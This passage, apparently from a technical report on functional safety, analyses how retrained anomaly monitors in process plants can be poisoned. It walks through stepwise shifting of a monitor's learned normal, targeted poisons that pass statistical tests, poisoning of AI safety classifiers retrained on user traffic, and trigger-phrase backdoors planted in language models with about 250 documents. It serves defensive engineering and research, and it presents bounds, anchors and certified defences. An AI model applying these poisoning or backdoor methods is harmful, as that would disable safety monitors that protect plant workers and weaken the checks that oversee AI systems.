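Plant engineers may object that this is out of proportion. Technicians regularly recalibrate pressure transmitters without returning to the requirements specification each time. Retraining corrects a monitor that has become inaccurate, much as recalibration corrects a transmitter that has drifted, so it could also count as maintenance.

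The text of the first edition goes against this. A note to the definition of the software life cycle reads: "Software cannot be maintained; rather, it is modified." The standard exempts only "replacement in kind" from its modification procedures, such as exchanging a valve for an identical one, whereas retraining is meant to produce a model that differs from the old one. The rules for modifying software also apply to fixed program languages, and the examples given of these include the alarm level of a transmitter. Even changing that one number by hand therefore counts as modifying software.

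Retraining, unlike calibration, has no outside reference, and this is a better reason than the wording to treat it as a modification. To calibrate a transmitter, a technician applies a known pressure, say 20.0 bar from a test instrument, and adjusts the transmitter until it reads 20.0. The plant must keep the test instrument itself calibrated, and an adversary who raises the pressure in the vessel does not change the reference. In retraining, the readings that may be wrong also set the algorithm's standard for what is normal. Recalibration also leaves the trip limit at 28 bar and makes the pressure measurement more accurate, whereas retraining moves the limit.

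The reply is right about some updates. A plant could reasonably handle an update as calibration if the algorithm learns a single correction for a transmitter's offset, compares it with an independent test instrument and cannot change any limit. But calibration would be a poor description of what a monitor does when it learns from four weeks of its own data.

### How many tests a new model needs

Suppose the plant accepts that each new model needs testing and wants to show statistically that it works. If a model misses a dangerous condition with probability p, the chance that it detects all of n independent test demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true probability is below p, the plant needs enough successful tests to make this chance no larger than 0.05:

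n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.01, this gives 298.07, so the plant needs 299 tests without a single miss. The standard does not prescribe 95 per cent for this purpose. For hardware failure rates taken from experience, a note in the first edition asks for a confidence limit of at least 70 per cent, which requires fewer tests:

| PFD to be shown | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 70% confidence |
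|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 29 | 12 |
| Below 0.01 | 299 | 120 |
| Below 0.001 | 2,995 | 1,204 |

The first row does not support a risk reduction credit of 10 for an alarm that an operator has to answer, even though it looks easy to meet. If the monitor and the operator each fail one time in ten, the layer fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, a risk reduction factor of only about 5. If the monitor's failure probability is 0.01 instead, the factor rises to about 9, so even a modest credit requires the second row.

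Like the count of hours of safe operation, the count of test demands restarts at zero with each retraining. A monitor retrained weekly would need 52 × 299 = 15,548 test demands a year. The vessel faces about 0.1 real demands a year, so it would take about 3,000 years to supply the 299 for one model. Nearly all the tests must therefore come from simulation. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the British engineering institution IET recommends synthetic data for rare conditions but warns that such data are only as representative as the model that generated them.

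Under the rule that no test may fail, the plant would also reject many good monitors. A model with a true PFD of 0.005, half the allowed maximum, passes all 299 tests with probability 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22 per cent. The plant could allow one miss, but it would then need 473 tests for the same confidence. Retraining after a failed test and trying again undermines the calculation. If each retrained model has a PFD of exactly 0.01, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so in a year of weekly attempts the chance that at least one passes is about 93 per cent.

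The vessel's simple monitor does not need this arithmetic, since an engineer can read its centre, add 2 bar and know exactly when it will raise an alarm. Complex models need the testing because nobody can read their behaviour from their parameters.

### Why a targeted poison passes

The calculation assumes that the test demands are representative of the demands the monitor will face, but an adversary does not have to respect that assumption. Suppose a poisoned network detects every dangerous condition except one unusual combination of pressure, temperature and flow, which makes up one in 10,000 of the representative demands. The chance that this combination appears among 299 tests is 1 − 0.9999²⁹⁹, or about 3 per cent, so the poisoned network passes about 97 per cent of the time.

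The test result is not even wrong. Averaged over representative demands, the model's PFD really is 0.0001. But the adversary knows the combination and can bring it about. With the rates used earlier, 0.1 ordinary demands a year and 0.01 successful attacks, the monitor's PFD over all demands is

(0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1) / 0.11 ≈ 0.09.

A monitor that appeared good enough for a risk reduction factor of 10,000 provides a factor of about 11, and it provides no risk reduction during the attack.

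More tests would help little, because finding the combination with 95 per cent probability would take almost 30,000 of them, and the adversary could choose a rarer one. The IET guidance separates the inputs expected in normal use from the adversarial domain, which is the inputs a model may receive from an attacker. Engineers can learn very little about the second from a random sample of the first. They can search the adversarial domain deliberately for weaknesses, but they cannot derive a PFD from a search that finds nothing.

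A cruder poison, such as one that shifts a network's learned normal pressure from 20 to 23 bar, is easier to catch. A few test demands at 24 bar would reveal it if the plant had fixed them in advance. Splitting one data set into training and test parts, as is usual, would not be enough. If somebody raised the pressure for the whole four weeks, both parts would contain the raised readings, and the network would pass the test despite the poisoning. The IET guidance calls for sufficient independence between the two sets. To guard against poisoning, that should mean taking the test data from a different source.

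### Retraining offline

Retraining is still possible despite these difficulties, but the model in service must not learn by itself. According to the IET guidance, learning during operation is inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards wherever it can affect safety, because each change needs an impact assessment and renewed verification and validation before the system returns to service. The alternative is to retrain and test a copy offline, which, as noted earlier, also reconciles CISA's advice with TR 5469.

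In the 2024 presentation by Myklebust and colleagues, Niclas Flehmig, a doctoral researcher who works with Lundteigen, describes an architecture for this. It extends one in TR 5469, in which a supervisor can restrict an AI component's output or switch to a simpler backup. Flehmig divides the supervisor's work among three parts:

- A monitoring component watches the model's inputs and outputs, looks for outliers and drift, and calculates an index of how far the model has degraded.
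- An updating component retrains the model offline, using one of several methods, and delivers a version that has been verified again.
- A human supervisor controls both and decides what to do with their results.

For the vessel, the main gain is that the monitor no longer receives a new centre automatically every Friday. The supervisor can compare each new centre with the old one, ask why it moved and refuse it. The plant can also retrain less often. Four models a year would need 1,196 successful tests at the 0.01 level, far fewer than the 15,548 needed for weekly retraining. The drawback is that the plant has to tolerate more false alarms from the old model between updates.

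Flehmig lists adversarial inputs among the challenges that arise in operation, but the presentation describes a concept and reports no tests against poisoning. Much depends on the supervisor, who has every reason to approve after receiving a degradation index, a retrained model and a successful test report. If all three come from the same historian, the approval adds no independent evidence. The supervisor needs at least one source that an adversary with access to the readings cannot change, such as a test instrument or a set of test signals that predates the data.

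### Approving changes in advance

American medical device law offers another middle course. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a device before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

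The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, finalised in December 2024, asks manufacturers to describe planned modifications, which should be specific enough for them to verify and validate. It also asks for a protocol covering data management, retraining, performance evaluation and how updates reach users, and for an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes. If a modified version fails its performance evaluation, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version.

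A plant could write a similar plan for the vessel. It might allow the centre to move between 19 and 21.5 bar, at most once a quarter, using data from a named transmitter that a technician has checked against a test instrument. Engineers would analyse the impact once for the whole range, assuming the worst case of an alarm at 23.5 bar. Each quarter they would only need to confirm that the new centre was within the range, run the tests and record the change.

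IEC 61511 has no procedure of this kind. Clause 17 requires authorisation before work begins, but the first edition does not require every authorisation to start from scratch. A plant could reasonably treat the plan as its impact analysis and still have a named person approve each new version. An assessor might disagree, particularly for a function inside the SIS, so the plant should settle the point before relying on the plan.

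The method works well for the vessel because a range of centres is easy to describe and both ends are easy to test. Such a plan is much harder to write for a neural network. For example, the rule "The weights may change, provided that accuracy stays above 99 per cent" limits average performance, and a targeted poisoning attack can stay within that limit.

Approving a plan also approves any poisoning that stays within its limits, as with the changes that a provider can determine in advance under the EU AI Act. An adversary could therefore move the centre from 20 to 21.5 bar without violating the plan. But the engineers have already assumed an alarm at 23.5 bar in their analysis, so the adversary gains nothing beyond what they allowed for. To move the centre to 23 bar, the adversary would have to get past a person who can see that the plan does not permit it.

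## How an adversary shifts a monitor through its retraining data

A plan that fixes the range of the vessel's centre in advance also limits an adversary. Without such a plan, each new model is often checked only against the one it replaces. Researchers have tested how far an attacker can exploit this, first on detectors for network traffic and water plants, and more recently on safety filters for AI systems.

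### The retraining loop

A plant that retrains a monitor automatically usually leaves out readings that set off an alarm, so that the monitor does not learn to treat a fault as normal. Kravchik and colleagues, whose test of two detectors is described earlier, assume such a filter in all their experiments. The filter keeps sudden changes out of the training set but not gradual ones, because the model that filters the readings is retrained on those that pass.

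Suppose the plant retrains the vessel's monitor every four weeks, using only the readings since the last retraining. With the centre at 20 bar, readings up to 22 bar pass the filter. If an adversary holds the pressure at 21.5 bar for four weeks, no alarm sounds and the centre moves to 21.5 bar. Readings up to 23.5 bar now pass. After another four weeks at 23 bar, the centre is 23 bar and the alarm limit is 25 bar. A reading of 23 bar would have set off the alarm eight weeks earlier, but every reading in those eight weeks was within the limits at the time.

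If the monitor accepts readings up to w bar from its centre, each retraining can move the centre by at most w bar, so k retrainings can move it by up to kw bar. This limit slows the attacker, but the total shift can keep growing with each retraining.

### Constraints on the attacker

The attacker has to keep the poisoned readings below the alarm threshold. Otherwise the plant discards them, and somebody may investigate their source.

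The retrained monitor must also avoid false alarms during normal operation, because a sudden run of them would draw attention to it. The vessel's monitor will raise false alarms once its centre has moved far enough, but a neural network is more flexible and may learn to accept a false signal while still accepting the normal ones.

A longer attack is also harder to carry out, because normal drift can disrupt it and watchful operators can notice it. If the attacker controls only some of the data, clean readings keep entering the training set and counteract the shift.

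### The first test on industrial detectors

The study by Kravchik and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2020 and at a conference in 2021, was the first to demonstrate poisoning of neural-network detectors that a plant retrains on its own sensor data. Their detectors were autoencoders. At each time step, the detector compares every signal x with its reconstruction x̂ and takes the largest difference. It raises an alarm if

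min (over the last W time steps) of max (over all signals) |x̂ − x| > τ,

where τ is the alarm threshold. In other words, at least one signal must differ from its reconstruction by more than τ at every one of the last W steps, so a brief spike causes no false alarm. The researchers scaled the signals so that the normal range had a width of 1. Their usual threshold of 0.2 was therefore a fifth of that range.

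The attacker in the study can falsify one sensor but cannot enter the plant's protected network, so the controller and the detector receive the same false value. The researchers consider this realistic for a plant with sensors spread over a large area and a controller in a guarded room. They also assume the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its learned parameters and retraining schedule, because states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems.

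The plant data came from SWaT, the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a small working treatment plant with six stages at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its public dataset records 51 sensor and actuator states every second, over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Kravchik and colleagues chose seven attacks that falsify a water-level sensor's readings. In one, the false readings show a nearly empty tank, so the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The dataset contains only the false values for the attack periods, so the researchers applied the same manipulations to recordings of normal operation.

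They wrote two algorithms to generate poison, a simple one and one that uses the detector's gradients, and allowed each up to 300 rounds per attack. An attack counted as hidden if the retrained detector raised no alarm during it and none on normal data. The window length is the number of time steps that the autoencoder reconstructs together:

| Window length | Attacks hidden, simple algorithm | Poisoning samples | Attacks hidden, gradient algorithm | Poisoning samples |
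|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 | 5 of 7 | 1 to 9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 | 5 of 7 | 5 to 21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 | 4 of 7 | 9 to 11 |

Of the 56 combinations, 45 succeeded. An attacker can use whichever algorithm works, and only one attack failed with every algorithm, at window lengths of 10 or more. Longer windows mostly meant the attacker needed more poisoning samples. With the simple algorithm, for example, one attack needed a single sample at a window length of 2 but 32 at a length of 30. A longer window would weaken detection only slightly. On all the attacks in the dataset, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.846 at a length of 1 to 0.824 at a length of 40.

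The alarm threshold mattered more. Two of the seven attacks change the water level gradually, and at the usual threshold of 0.2 each required only one or two poisoning samples at every window length. The researchers therefore tested these two and one other attack at a threshold of 0.1, and the table shows those results. Ten of the 24 combinations failed, and one of the gradual attacks succeeded only at a window length of 2.

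The equivalent on the vessel would be to narrow the band from 2 bar to 1, which would halve the distance that each retraining can move the centre. A narrower band can cause more false alarms, though Kravchik and colleagues found that they could lower the threshold to 0.05 on the SWaT data without any. That dataset covers less than two weeks, and a plant that drifts enough to need retraining would probably have less room to lower the threshold without false alarms.

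The study also has limits that favour the defender. Attackers often needed more poisoning data than there was original training data. On artificial signals, each round took 28 to 84 seconds on a cloud server, so 300 rounds would take two to seven hours. The researchers considered the algorithms too slow to poison a plant in real time. The detectors modelled only three or four signals each. The study also used recorded data, which cannot show how a real controller would respond to a false reading and so change the other signals.

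### An earlier test that found the detectors robust

Two of the same researchers had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020). They used the same kinds of algorithm on the same dataset, and their detector withstood all ten attacks they tested. They concluded that attackers cannot easily manipulate detectors that model a physical process.

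Most of these attacks set a sensor far outside its normal range. In one, the water level reached 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. The researchers then weakened the attacks, and four of the weakened versions succeeded at first. Three failed once the detector modelled two more related signals. The fourth had needed no poisoning because it was already below the detector's threshold of 0.2, and it failed when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.1.

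The later study cast doubt on the advice to model more signals. Two attacks that failed in 2020 against a detector with four signals succeeded in the later study against a detector with the same four, using one or two poisoning samples at the shortest window. The most likely reason is that the researchers reproduced the attacks in 2020 with the false values recorded in the testbed, but later did so by applying milder manipulations to normal data.

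A successful attack proves that poisoning is possible under the stated conditions, but a failed one shows only that two particular algorithms did not find a way to do it. Still, the 2020 paper gives good reason to think that extreme false values are much harder to hide than moderate ones. This is only partly reassuring for the vessel, because its dangerous range begins at 28 bar, not far above normal operating pressure.

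### A simulated chemical plant

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) tested poisoning on two more sets of water data, and it also succeeded in most of those tests. Because recorded data cannot react to an attack, they also used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard computer simulation of a chemical plant. The simulated plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a stripper and a compressor, and in the version they used, twenty control loops respond to 41 measurements.

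The plant's response made the attacker's task much harder. Control loops compensated for small false readings, and large ones triggered an immediate shutdown. The same attack could succeed or fail depending on when it began, and the poisoned data could shut the plant down too early. The researchers had to predict how the plant would respond before they could find poisoned data that raised no alarm.

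All four attacks succeeded, using between 4 and 11 poisoning samples. Without poisoning, the detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack. After poisoning, it raised none in three of the attacks. In the fourth, it raised 71 just before the plant shut down, after the attacker had stopped interfering.

The attacker in this study aimed to shut the plant down and cause a loss of production. Fixed safety limits on pressure, temperature and levels triggered the shutdown, even though the detector raised no alarm. In one attack, the attacker falsified the flow out of the separator, and a limit on the stripper level stopped the plant. The vessel's 28-bar trip could act the same way, provided it reads a sensor the attacker has not falsified.

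In 2022, Kravchik and colleagues also tested poisoning by an attacker who does not know the detector's design. Using artificial signals, they calculated poison for an autoencoder and used it to train a convolutional network, another common type of neural network. The poison shifted the second detector by a comparable amount, but not enough to hide the attack in any of the 70 tests. Needing to know the design is therefore a real obstacle for outsiders, but a much smaller one for an employee or a supplier.

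### Network traffic and contaminated archives

Before these industrial studies, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) showed that an attacker could poison detectors of unusual network traffic by shifting what the detectors had learned as normal. The detectors most affected used principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many correlated signals by a few common patterns. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) derived bounds on such attacks for detectors that, like the vessel's monitor, measure distance from a learned centre.

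Retraining offline, as the IET guidance requires for safety functions, removes the automatic loop but still relies on the archive. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested what happens when attack data enter that archive under the label "normal". This can happen if someone tampers with the historian, but also by accident, for example when an engineer marks the wrong start time for an incident. The researchers trained eleven types of detector on SWaT data and added attack samples equal to between 1 and 10 per cent of the training set. These are the F1 scores for five of them when the researchers chose the added samples at random:

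| Detector | Clean training data | With 1% attack samples |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.440 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.398 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 0.305 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.335 |
| PCA | 0.813 | At least 0.768 |

The PCA figure is its worst result across all the tests, including those with 10 per cent attack data. Adding 1 per cent attack data at least halved the scores of the three detectors that did best on clean data. A plant that chooses its monitor by accuracy on clean data may therefore choose one of the easiest to corrupt. Isolation forest, the most stable of the eleven detectors, lost none of its score, but it missed 42 per cent of attack samples even when trained on clean data.

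Rubinstein and colleagues found PCA vulnerable to attacks designed for it, whereas Ozbek and colleagues added samples without tailoring them to any detector. PCA's stability in the Ozbek test is therefore good evidence that it tolerates labelling errors, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand an adversary who knows which method the plant uses. Ozbek and colleagues also kept the data for setting the alarm threshold clean, which a plant with a compromised historian could not count on.

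Plants use archived data to design controllers as well as monitors. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) considers an attacker who alters such data so that the resulting controller performs badly, while the data still look normal to a common statistical test. If a plant derived both its controller settings and its monitor's parameters from one poisoned archive, the poisoned data could cause an excursion and also keep the monitor from detecting it. The standard's independence rules require a plant to assess shared causes like this.

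### Safety classifiers retrained on user traffic

Companies that offer AI models often place a classifier in front of them to block harmful requests. Users keep finding new ways around these classifiers, so developers retrain them on examples from live traffic. This creates a loop similar to the one in a plant, except that any user can contribute data.

One version of this loop, called Rapid Response, collects requests that got past the classifier, generates variations of them and retrains the classifier on the result. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic uses it in its safeguards. In the paper's laboratory tests, poisoning 1 per cent of the training data made a classifier miss up to 96 per cent of targeted harmful requests in some attacks and block up to 100 per cent of targeted harmless requests in others. The attacker could influence only the examples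 of harmful requests, not the harmless examples or the labels.

The second kind of attack also matters for plants, because operators may switch off a monitor that has learned to raise false alarms in one operating mode, even though it does not hide a dangerous pressure.

Defences reduced the effect in these tests. Replacing one component of the retraining process with a model hardened against manipulation cut the false alarm rate in one attack from 98 per cent to zero. The researchers expect an attacker who adapts to the defence to do better. Huang and colleagues conclude that a system of this kind cannot combine fast adaptation, good performance on unfamiliar requests and robustness to manipulated data. Plant operators face a similar choice when they decide how quickly a monitor should follow drift.

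Developers have made that choice in different ways. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier in commercial use that finds its own failures in live traffic and learns from them with minimal human confirmation. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one that developers update mainly by revising a written list of permitted and forbidden intentions, and only rarely by retraining. New attacks or errors trigger an investigation but never change the active rules automatically. The system records the source of each example and limits how many it takes from each source, so that no single user dominates the sample. No person or program can approve a change it proposed. This process is probably closer to clause 17 of IEC 61511 than most plants' retraining scripts are, but it adapts more slowly.

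Some developers also use people's ratings of an AI model's answers to train the model itself. Rando and Tramèr showed that an attacker who supplies some of those ratings can plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

### How much poison a large model needs

Dilution by clean data protects the vessel's monitor to some extent. If 250 of its 40,320 readings are 3 bar too high, the centre rises by

250 × 3 / 40,320 ≈ 0.02 bar.

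Doubling the number of clean readings would cut the effect by about half. Kravchik and Shabtai similarly found that the amount of poisoned data needed to attack their autoencoders grew almost in proportion to the training set.

Large language models behave differently. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. Here, the phrase made the model produce meaningless text.

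The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data for the largest models, which had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples they needed.

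Backdoors may resist dilution because a large model can learn a separate response to a rare trigger without changing what it does otherwise. The vessel's monitor has only one parameter, so anything that changes its response at 25 bar also changes it at 20. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that their autoencoders resisted poisoning partly because they had few parameters. A typical detector in the 2022 study had 68,160, compared with 13 billion in the largest language model. If this explanation is right, replacing a small monitor with a very large one could make targeted poisoning easier, even if the new monitor is more accurate. Nobody in these studies tested this on plant data, and a language model learning a phrase is only loosely comparable to a plant monitor being retrained.

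Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data. How long poison affects a plant's monitor depends partly on the retraining method. If engineers rebuild the monitor each time from only the last four weeks of readings, old poison loses its direct influence after four weeks. If they update the previous model instead, that influence may last longer.

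### Laboratory results and real incidents

All of these successful attacks used recorded data, simulations or models that the researchers controlled. Neither Kravchik and colleagues nor Ozbek and colleagues report that anyone poisoned a working plant's monitor. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release. Huang and colleagues describe a vulnerability, not an incident, and before publishing they told the developers they thought might be affected.

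The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. A successfully poisoned monitor raises no alarm, and a plant that later finds the monitor's centre in the wrong place may well attribute this to drift. But attackers who can reach a plant's systems often have more direct options. In the Triton attack, they loaded malware into the safety controllers, which did not require weeks of manipulating retraining data.

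An analyst can write the rate of successful poisoning as a × s, where a is how often somebody with the necessary access tries and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The laboratory results give some guidance on s. An analyst could reasonably assume a value close to 1 for an attacker who controls a relevant sensor, knows the detector and has months to work. For an outsider who does not know the design, the failed transfer to a convolutional network supports a lower value. No experiment can measure a, so most of the uncertainty in the rate of 0.01 successful attacks a year used earlier comes from how often anyone would try.

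## Limits on poisoning set by the training procedure

The experiments described so far tested particular attacks on particular detectors. A proof can cover every attack that satisfies its assumptions, including untried ones. Kloft and Laskov consider such analysis indispensable because security depends on what an adversary could do, while experiments mostly show what happens on average. For a monitor as simple as the vessel's, the proofs are only a few lines long.

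### A centre that moves with every reading

Suppose the monitor no longer waits for Friday but updates its centre c after every reading x that it accepts:

c ← (1 − α)c + αx, provided that |x − c| ≤ r.

Each update moves the centre c by α(x − c), where x is the new reading and α is its weight. The monitor accepts only readings within a distance r of the centre, so no single reading can move the centre by more than αr. With α = 0.01 and r = 2 bar, this limit is 0.02 bar, and moving the centre from 20 to 26 bar takes at least 300 updates. An adversary who always supplies a reading 2 bar above the current centre needs exactly 300.

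Making 300 updates takes five hours at one update a minute and 300 days at one a day. The update schedule therefore matters as much as α, and the plant has to prevent the adversary from changing either.

Kloft and Laskov prove the same result for detectors with any number of signals. They measure the shift in units of r and use a window of n past points, where n corresponds to 1/α. After i hostile points, the centre has moved i/n units. For the vessel, 300 hostile points with a window of 100 move the centre 3 units, or 6 bar.

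A detector that never discards old readings is much harder to move, because each new reading counts for less than the one before. If it starts with n readings, i hostile readings can shift it by at most ln(1 + i/n) units. With 100 starting readings, moving it by 3 units takes at least 100 × (e³ − 1), or about 1,909 hostile readings. Moving it by 10 units takes more than two million, compared with 1,000 for the detector that discards old readings. But a detector that keeps them all soon stops following genuine drift.

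Kloft and Laskov also tested a detector that discards the old point nearest to each new one. The shift still grew in proportion to the number of hostile points, although this rule might be expected to preserve more of the original data. With many signals, the shift grew faster than under the simple update rule.

### When only some readings are hostile

The adversary has a harder task if clean readings keep arriving. Let ν be the share of accepted readings that are hostile, and let the others average 20 bar. If the centre is D bar above 20, a hostile reading raises it by αr and a clean one lowers it by αD on average. The two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift settles at

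D = νr/(1 − ν).

At ν = 0.1, this distance is 0.22 bar. The centre covers 93 per cent of it in the first 300 updates, so the adversary gains little by continuing. The formula describes an average, and the actual centre varies around it with a standard deviation of about 0.05 bar if the clean readings are steady.

The corresponding theorem by Kloft and Laskov rests on strict assumptions. Every point has the same probability of being hostile, independently of the others. Clean points come from one unchanging distribution, centred on the detector's original centre, and all lie within r of that centre. The detector also accepts all clean points, however far its centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this last assumption artificial and drop it in a later theorem.

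Without that assumption, the ceiling can disappear. If every clean reading is exactly 20 bar, the expected shift reaches r at ν = 0.5. With a larger hostile share, the monitor begins to reject clean readings, and nothing pulls the centre back. If the clean readings are spread evenly between 19 and 21 bar, the ceiling disappears once more than a third of incoming readings are hostile. When the centre passes 21 bar, the monitor first rejects the lowest clean readings, which pull the centre back most.

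The assumption of independence is just as important, because an adversary who controls a tenth of a day's 1,440 readings could use them all in a row. Those 144 readings would raise the centre by 2.88 bar, thirteen times the expected ceiling. The monitor would then reject every clean reading at 20 bar, so the centre would stay where it was. Each rejection would also raise an alarm, which somebody should notice.

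The theory is quite accurate when hostile and clean points are mixed at random. Kloft and Laskov tested it on web traffic with 20 kinds of attack and calculated that an adversary would need to control between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the attack. When they simulated one attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2 per cent, the adversary succeeded with 16 per cent of the traffic and failed with 14 per cent.

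A busy website receives requests from so many people that controlling 15 per cent of the requests is expensive. But the vessel has only one pressure transmitter, and anyone who falsifies its output controls every reading, so ν is 1 for as long as the attack lasts. The plant benefits from the ceiling only if it has a steady supply of readings that the adversary cannot influence.

### A fixed anchor

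One more rule restores a ceiling for every value of ν. After each update, the program checks the centre against a fixed anchor c₀ and, if necessary, moves it back until

|c − c₀| ≤ d.

The highest pressure the monitor can then accept is c₀ + d + r. With an anchor at 20 bar, d = 1.5 bar and r = 2 bar, this is 23.5 bar, the same worst case as in the change plan that engineers could approve in advance. This limit holds for any data, any number of updates and any level of adversary skill.

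The plant could also fix the filter instead of the centre, so that only readings between 18 and 22 bar ever enter the training set. Since the centre is an average of accepted readings, it cannot leave that range. The table gives the highest expected shift in bar under each rule, with clean readings steady at 20 bar:

| Hostile share ν | Filter moves with the centre | Moving filter and anchor, d = 1.5 | Filter fixed at 18 to 22 bar |
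|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | No ceiling | 1.50 | 2.00 |

If the vessel switches to a product that properly runs at 23 bar, an anchored monitor cannot adapt until somebody sets a new anchor. Setting the new anchor needs as much protection as the anchor itself. If the plant resets c₀ to the current centre every quarter, the adversary can gain 1.5 bar each time and reach 26 bar within a year. The new value should come from a source other than the readings, such as the new product's specification.

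The width r must also stay fixed. Many detectors calculate r from the recent spread of the data, so an adversary could widen it by making the readings fluctuate. If r grew from 2 to 4 bar, the monitor would accept pressures up to 25.5 bar even though the anchor had not moved. The adversary must therefore be unable to change c₀, d, r or the code that applies them.

### A cap on a network's output

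An anchor is harder to apply to a neural network, because small changes to many thousands of parameters can together change its behaviour a great deal. Engineers can limit the network's output instead. The autoencoders that Kravchik and colleagues tested used tanh in their last layer, which kept every output between −1 and 1. Normal signals ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, so an attack at the peak of the signal could add at most 0.5, however long the poisoning continued.

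On the vessel, normal readings of 18 to 22 bar would correspond to −0.5 to 0.5. The network could then never reconstruct a pressure above 24 bar. With the study's usual alarm threshold of 0.2, or 0.8 bar on this scale, a sustained reading above 24.8 bar would always raise an alarm, whatever the network had learned.

The cap does not stop false readings that are plausible in themselves but come at the wrong time. The researchers hid attacks of size 0.9 at the lowest point of the signal, where a false value could stay within the normal range.

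The cap also stays fixed only if the scaling constants do. If the retraining script rescales the data each time and the adversary has moved the readings to between 21 and 25 bar, the highest possible output becomes 27 bar. Adding the alarm threshold gives 27.8 bar, just below the trip limit. The plant therefore has to protect the scaling constants and the alarm threshold as well as the network's design.

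### Certified defences and outlier removal

Researchers call a training method a certified defence if it comes with a proven limit on the effect of poisoning. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied defenders who first remove outliers and then train a classifier on the remaining data. If the adversary adds poisoned points equal to a fraction ε of the clean data, the classifier's average loss, a measure of its errors, is at most approximately the smallest value over all models θ of

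average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × largest loss of θ on any point the filter admits.

A strict filter makes the second term small because the adversary has only mild points to choose from. The bound is approximate because it assumes that the data set is large enough for training and test errors to be similar, and that removing outliers hardly changes the clean data.

In one test, the classifier had to tell handwritten ones from sevens, and the adversary added poison equal to 30 per cent of the clean data. With a filter based on the true centre of each class, the certified limit on the error rate was 7 per cent, and no attack the researchers tried raised the error rate above 4 per cent. When the filter calculated the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error rate to 40 per cent. The vessel's moving filter has the same weakness, and the remedy in both cases is to base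 the filter's reference on data that the adversary cannot change.

A fixed filter is not always enough. On a set of film reviews, poison equal to 3 per cent of the clean data raised the error rate from 12 to 23 per cent despite such a filter. These reviews have many irrelevant features, which makes poisoned examples easier to hide. The guarantee also covers only average error, so it would not rule out poison aimed at particular inputs.

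### Voting among models trained on separate data

A second family of defences gives a guarantee for each individual input. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote. A fixed function of each sample's content assigns it to a part, so adding or removing a sample affects only one model.

If n₁ models vote for the winning answer and n₂ for the only alternative, the result cannot change until the adversary has added or removed more than

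ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

samples. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the alternative and 0 otherwise. Division by two is necessary because a model that changes sides takes a vote from one answer and gives it to the other. Altering a sample counts as two changes, since it removes the old sample and adds a new one.

Suppose the vessel has 101 such models and that, at 25 bar, 90 of them vote for an alarm and 11 do not. The formula gives ρ = 39, so the alarm is certain to survive 39 added or removed readings, or 19 altered ones. At one reading a minute, an attacker who falsifies the transmitter's readings exceeds the limit of 19 altered readings in 20 minutes.

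Adding more models would not solve the problem. A week of false readings is 10,080 altered samples, which count as 20,160 changes. To tolerate that many changes, the vote would need at least 40,320 models, even if they all agreed. That is one model for every reading in the four-week training set. Certified budgets suit data sets with many contributors, few of them hostile, but an adversary who controls a sensor writes every sample while the attack lasts.

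An engineer could get a more useful guarantee by training a separate model on each day's readings and having the models vote. Four weeks of readings would give 28 models, and a falsified day would affect only one of them. If all 28 would normally recognise a dangerous pressure, the vote would tolerate 13 falsified days, or 14 if a tie counts as an alarm, but four full weeks of falsification would still defeat it. Each model would also learn from much less data, and genuine drift would make the models disagree. The plant would have to protect the timestamps and avoid using yesterday's monitor to filter today's readings, since a poisoned day could then influence the models for later days.

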